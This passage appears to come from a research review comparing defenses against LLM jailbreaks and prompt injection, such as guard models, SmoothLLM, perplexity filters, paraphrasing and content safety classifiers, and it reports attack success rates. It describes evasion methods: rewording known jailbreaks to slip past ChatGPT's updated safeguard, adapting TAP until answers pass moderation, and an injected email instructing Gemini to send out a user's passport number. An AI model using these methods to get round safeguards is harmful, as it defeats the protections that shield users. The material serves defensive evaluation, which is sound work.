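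The guard model is an eight-billion-parameter classifier that checks both the prompt and the answer. It was the only safeguard that seemed worth having against the genetic search, but the rewriting attack still succeeded 19% of the time. That attack used a median of 24 candidate prompts per request, compared with 720 for the genetic search. Alotaibi and Ahmed explain that the guard detects the genetic search's framing sentences as a jailbreak attempt, while the rewriting attack rephrases the request so that it looks harmless.

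With the guard, 81% of the rewriting attempts failed, compared with 78% with no safeguard. The difference is only nine successes in 300 attempts, which could easily be chance, so the 81% is weak support for their claim that the guard isn't useless. The system prompt did best against this attack, although it had done nothing against the genetic search.

The SmoothLLM-style vote helped somewhat on Vicuna. On the same prompts from the genetic search, it cut the attack success rate from 76% to 54%. When the search was aimed at the vote itself, it cut the rate from 74% to 60%. The vote gave no clear protection on Llama 2 7B, where the success rate rose from 15% to 17% on prompts from the ordinary search and from 42% to 53% on prompts aimed at the vote. Neither increase is statistically significant.

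The 42% means that the prompts aimed at the vote also worked far better on the undefended model than the ordinary ones did. Searching for a prompt that survives random changes may produce a stronger jailbreak in general. Some of the increase could also come from more searching, since each search against a safeguard began with the prompts from the undefended search. Still, Robey and colleagues had seen no such gain when they adapted GCG suffixes to SmoothLLM.

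Alotaibi and Ahmed also used the genetic search to attack all seven safeguards at once on Vicuna, and it succeeded only 2% of the time. But the combined system refused 83 of 100 harmless requests, compared with 8 for Vicuna alone. Without the guard model, the other six safeguards let 57% of attacks succeed and still refused 82 of the harmless requests.

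## Human attackers and deployed systems

Programs generated most of the attacks in the tests so far, but people wrote jailbreaks first and kept sharing them online. In *Do Anything Now*, Shen, Chen and colleagues (2023) collected 15,140 prompts that people had shared between December 2022 and December 2023 through Reddit, Discord, prompt-sharing websites and public datasets. They classed 1,405 of these as jailbreaks, relying mostly on users' own labels.

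### What people write

Of the 803 accounts that shared a jailbreak, 632 did so only once. But 28 accounts kept refining jailbreaks for more than 100 days and produced about nine each.

The jailbreaks averaged 555 tokens, one and a half times the length of the regular prompts. Much of that length probably sets up a pretense. *Jailbreaking ChatGPT via Prompt Engineering* (2023) sorted a collection of jailbreaks by strategy and found that all but two involved pretending, such as playing a character. A pretense has to be written in sentences that the model can follow, so a perplexity filter has little to detect.

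Many of these prompts are templates to which a user can add any request. *JailbreaksOverTime* (2025) describes how Jailbreak Chat collected them. Visitors voted a template up if it worked and down if it didn't, and they could change their votes later, so the ranking gave some indication of which templates had worked over time. A popular template has worked for many people with many different requests, so random typos are less likely to break it than to break a prompt from PAIR.

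The best evidence on how many such prompts these defenses would flag comes from smaller collections. Shen and colleagues took 79 prompts from Jailbreak Chat. The handwritten jailbreaks that Alon and Kamfonas's classifier missed probably came from the same 79. The strict filter in Xu and colleagues' comparison did block most handwritten templates, but it also raised many false alarms.

NVIDIA's check for long, fluent prompts suits this kind of text better. However, the regular prompts that Shen and colleagues collected averaged about 370 tokens, so length doesn't separate them well from jailbreaks. People who share prompts online tend to share elaborate ones, whether or not they are jailbreaks.

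### How ChatGPT's safeguards changed

Shen and colleagues also found that the five most effective jailbreaks succeeded 95% of the time on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. The oldest of these five had been online for more than 240 days. After OpenAI released a new version of ChatGPT on 6 November 2023, about 71% of the jailbreaks succeeded less than 10% of the time. Shen and colleagues inferred that OpenAI had added a safeguard without announcing it.

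They then changed some of the words in the most effective jailbreaks:

| Words changed | Attack success rate |
|---|---|
| None | 47.7% |
| 1% | 51.7% |
| 5% | 77.8% |
| 10% | 85.7% |

The safeguard evidently depended in part on the exact wording of known jailbreaks. Paraphrasing prompts before they reach such a safeguard is therefore a risky defense, because it could disguise a jailbreak that the safeguard would have recognized.

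In JailbreakBench, replacing 5% of the words with synonyms had the opposite effect and usually disabled the role-play template on Vicuna. The two results are compatible if Vicuna had no protection against that template, because rewording could then damage the attack but had no safeguard to weaken. A provider can't assume that a transformation tested on an open model will help a commercial model that has its own safeguards.

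### A competition with more than 500 attackers

People can also adapt to a defense. Nasr and colleagues ran a competition in which more than 500 people attacked AI assistants for $20,000 in prizes. The 40 challenges came from AgentDojo, a benchmark in which an assistant uses tools such as a calendar or a messaging service. Contestants wrote text that the assistant would come across while doing a task for someone else, watched the assistant's reasoning and actions, and tried again. The organizers didn't say whether a defense was in place.

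Contestants beat every challenge, although the benchmark's static attacks had failed on every scenario. On a selected subset of scenarios, people succeeded in all of them and the automated search succeeded in 69%. Contestants produced 265 successful attacks against Spotlighting, which marks untrusted text with special characters, and 178 against Prompt Sandwiching, which repeats the user's request after the untrusted text.

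These results are for a large group, and a challenge counted as beaten if any contestant beat it. Most individual attempts failed. With GPT-5 as the assistant and the MELON defense in place, only 1% to 2% of submissions succeeded. At a 1% success rate, 300 independent attempts have a 95% chance of at least one success. The competition therefore shows that a defense is unlikely to withstand many motivated people with good feedback, but not how often a casual user would get through.

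The success rates per submission are a poor way to compare defenses. On five of six models, submissions succeeded more often with the detector PromptGuard than without it, and on Gemini 2.5 Flash the rate rose from 9.3% to 23.8%. A detector that only blocks text can't make an attack work better, so the rates probably rose because different people attempted the two versions or because contestants reused what they had learned. Contestants also earned more for shorter prompts, so they had a reason to resubmit trimmed versions of an attack that already worked.

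One table gives a success rate of 0.0% against MELON on Gemini 2.5 Pro, which seems to contradict the claim that people beat every challenge. Scoring may explain this, because the competition's automatic check required the assistant to complete both the user's task and the attacker's, while the paper's main results count only the attacker's task.

The competition covered only prompt injection. It included no perplexity filter, SmoothLLM or paraphraser, so it provides no direct evidence about these defenses. People writing in a text box usually produce readable text, which suggests that a perplexity filter would have missed most entries. But the competition rewarded short prompts, and short texts tend to have high perplexity, so a filter might do somewhat better against these entries than against a 555-token jailbreak from a forum.

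### Google's perplexity test on Gemini

Google DeepMind tested a perplexity filter on a commercial model and published the results in May 2025 in *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections*. This was also a test of prompt injection, not of jailbreaks by the user. In the first experiments, the user asked Gemini to summarize an email that contained an instruction to send the user's passport number to the attacker. The filter scored only the email.

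Google used three automated attacks. Beam Search starts with a readable instruction and adds random tokens that make Gemini more likely to obey. In Actor Critic, one model writes the instruction and another suggests improvements. The third is a version of TAP, the relative of PAIR. Google set the filter's threshold so that it flagged 1% of harmless emails. These are the shares of attack texts it detected on early versions of Gemini 1.5:

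| Attack | Kind of text | Gemini 1.5 Flash | Gemini 1.5 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beam Search | Readable, with random tokens added | 75% | 68.75% |
| Actor Critic | Readable | 0% | 0% |
| TAP | Readable | 0% | 0% |

Google writes that the filter works "extremely well" against Beam Search, though it missed between a quarter and a third of those texts. In a separate comparison, the best filter used 20-token windows and caught 90.5% at the same false positive rate. All these percentages are rough because the samples were probably small (68.75%, for example, is exactly 11 out of 16). The difference is still clear, since the filter detected most of the unreadable texts and none of the readable ones.

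The harmless emails were spam, which often contains web addresses and odd formatting. A filter that has to pass 99% of spam probably needs a higher threshold than one for ordinary mail, so it may miss more attacks. But the report describes even a 1% false positive rate as high, and by that standard the windowed filter that Jain and colleagues tested, which blocked 8.9% of harmless prompts on average, would be far from acceptable.

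### The same filter on Gemini 2.0

The results on Gemini 2.0 look much worse, mainly because Google measured something else. It took the most successful text that each attack had produced and counted how often that text worked across 500 conversations. The task now involved a calendar invitation instead of an email. An ordinary attack was made without the defense in place, and an adapted one was made with it. These are the success rates in percent:

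| Attack | No defense | Perplexity filter, ordinary attack | Perplexity filter, adapted attack | Paraphrasing, ordinary attack | Paraphrasing, adapted attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beam Search | 98.6 | 97.8 | 68.0 | 17.6 | 4.8 |
| Actor Critic | 96.8 | 65.4 | 75.0 | 53.0 | 31.2 |
| TAP | 100 | 99.8 | 62.4 | 77.4 | 95.2 |

The filter checks the same attack text in every conversation, so a given text either always passes or never does. If the filter catches nine of ten Beam Search texts and the tenth works 97.8% of the time, the table shows 97.8%, so the result is compatible with a high detection rate. This figure also describes the real danger better, because an attacker can make several texts, find one that passes, and send it to many people.

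Several adapted attacks did worse than the ordinary ones. Google suspects that the defended system gave the search less useful feedback, as happened with some defenses for image classifiers. An attacker can still use the ordinary attack, so the higher of the two success rates is the better guide to how well a defense works. For the perplexity filter, that rate is at least 75% for every attack.

Paraphrasing stopped more attacks than the filter did. On Gemini 1.5 Flash, it cut the success rate of Actor Critic from 97.6% to 1%, even though the attack text is readable. Prompt injection may be easier to disrupt this way than jailbreaking because it succeeds only if the model performs one exact action with the right details, whereas a jailbreak can succeed with many different harmful answers. Paraphrasing was much less effective on Gemini 2.0, where adapted TAP succeeded 95.2% of the time.

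Google found no loss of quality when it paraphrased harmless emails before Gemini summarized them. But rewording an email should have little effect on its summary, so this result is weak evidence that paraphrasing would preserve quality for requests that depend on exact wording.

The best defense in the adaptive tests was a classifier that was given the user's request and Gemini's proposed action, but was not given the untrusted text. It judged whether the action plausibly followed from the request. No adapted attack succeeded against it more than 3% of the time. This approach doesn't carry over to jailbreaks, because the user's request is itself the attack.

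### What companies use

NVIDIA's NeMo Guardrails, a toolkit for adding safeguards to language models, includes perplexity checks that developers can turn on. Their availability doesn't show how many services use them or what they catch there. In an early study, Shen and colleagues found that NeMo Guardrails lowered the success rate of forum jailbreaks by only 0.019, or about two percentage points, but they tested the toolkit rather than the perplexity checks in particular.

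SmoothLLM's results come from experiments by its creators and other researchers. These experiments don't show how it performs in a live chatbot, where users send long documents and code and attackers can keep trying. Its effect on answer quality would be an obstacle to using it there. Google writes that a defense is unlikely to reach production if it significantly harms Gemini's general abilities.

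Google trained Gemini 2.5 on prompt injection examples, including some derived from all three attacks. The training worked far better against unreadable text than against readable text. The success rate of Beam Search, which produces unreadable text, fell from 74.8% on Gemini 2.0 to 4.2% on Gemini 2.5 in the email task and from 98.6% to 0% in the calendar task. The success rate of TAP, which produces readable text, fell from 99.8% to 53.6% in the email task and from 100% to 94.6% in the calendar task. Adding a perplexity filter to Gemini 2.5 would therefore mostly stop attacks that the model already resists.

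Google also reports that the public versions of Gemini have further guardrails around the model. Companies sell or give away classifiers that can serve as such guardrails, including OpenAI's moderation service, Google's Model Armor and Meta's Llama Guard. Unlike a perplexity filter, these classifiers can flag a fluent prompt for its content. They can also check the model's answer, which must contain something harmful if the jailbreak worked, even if the prompt looked innocent.

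### Filters that respond to meaning

In *Jailbreaking Attacks vs. Content Safety Filters* (2026, first released in December 2025), Xin, Chen and colleagues tested six content safety filters against ten attacks on seven models. They used 417 harmful requests, each paired with a harmless one on the same topic. Five of the filters check both the prompt and the answer, and an attack passes only if neither check flags it. The sixth, GradSafe, checks only the prompt, using the gradients it produces in a language model.

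The table shows results on Mistral-7B, where all three fluent attacks succeeded at least 94% of the time without a filter. The last column comes from a test on ordinary requests with no jailbreak.

| Filter | AutoDAN (Liu and colleagues) passing | PAIR passing | TAP passing | Harmless requests flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI moderation | 37% | 18% | 28% | 5% |
| Llama Guard | 13% | 9% | 8% | 6% |
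| Prompt Guard | 0% | 0% | 2% | 100% |
| InjecGuard | 57% | 53% | 55% | 6% |
| GradSafe | 24% | 8% | 11% | 12% |
| OpenAI's o3 | 5% | 0% | 1% | 14% |

Llama Guard stopped about nine in ten of these fluent attacks, while perplexity filters usually stop almost none. Checking the model's answers helped most against AutoDAN, where Llama Guard flagged 67% of the prompts and 81% of the resulting answers. The two checks together missed 13%.

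Xin and colleagues conclude that at least one filter can detect nearly every attack. That claim is easy to satisfy because Prompt Guard, one of the filters they tested, also flagged every harmless request. In *JailbreakRadar*, by contrast, Prompt Guard let 85% of PAIR prompts through. The two studies may have counted different labels as detections, since Prompt Guard labels jailbreaks and injections separately.

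The results for o3, a general reasoning model that Xin and colleagues asked to act as a filter, are better evidence. o3 missed very little, but it took about seven seconds and cost about one cent per example, and it flagged 14% of the harmless requests. Those requests were deliberately difficult, such as one about the history of bomb technology, so the rate should be lower in ordinary use. Llama Guard took 0.028 seconds per example and had less than half as many false positives.

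Shen and colleagues found content filters much less useful in 2023. OpenAI's moderation service lowered the success rate of forum jailbreaks by only about nine percentage points. The filters may have improved since then, but the questions also differed. The earlier study counted answers about political lobbying and legal advice as violations, and a filter trained to detect violence or hate speech would not be expected to flag those.

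Most of the tests by Xin and colleagues used attacks that did not take the filters into account. In a smaller test, they adapted TAP to keep revising a prompt until the answer also passed OpenAI's moderation service. Its success rate rose from 28.4% to 88.3%, compared with 97.6% without a filter. The average number of rounds rose from 2.0 to 3.4. Xin and colleagues argue that jailbreaking still takes meaningfully more effort with filters, but one or two extra rounds would hardly deter an attacker who has automated the process. They tested the adapted attack only against the moderation service, which was one of the weaker filters against ordinary TAP, so the results don't show how much better Llama Guard or o3 would hold up.
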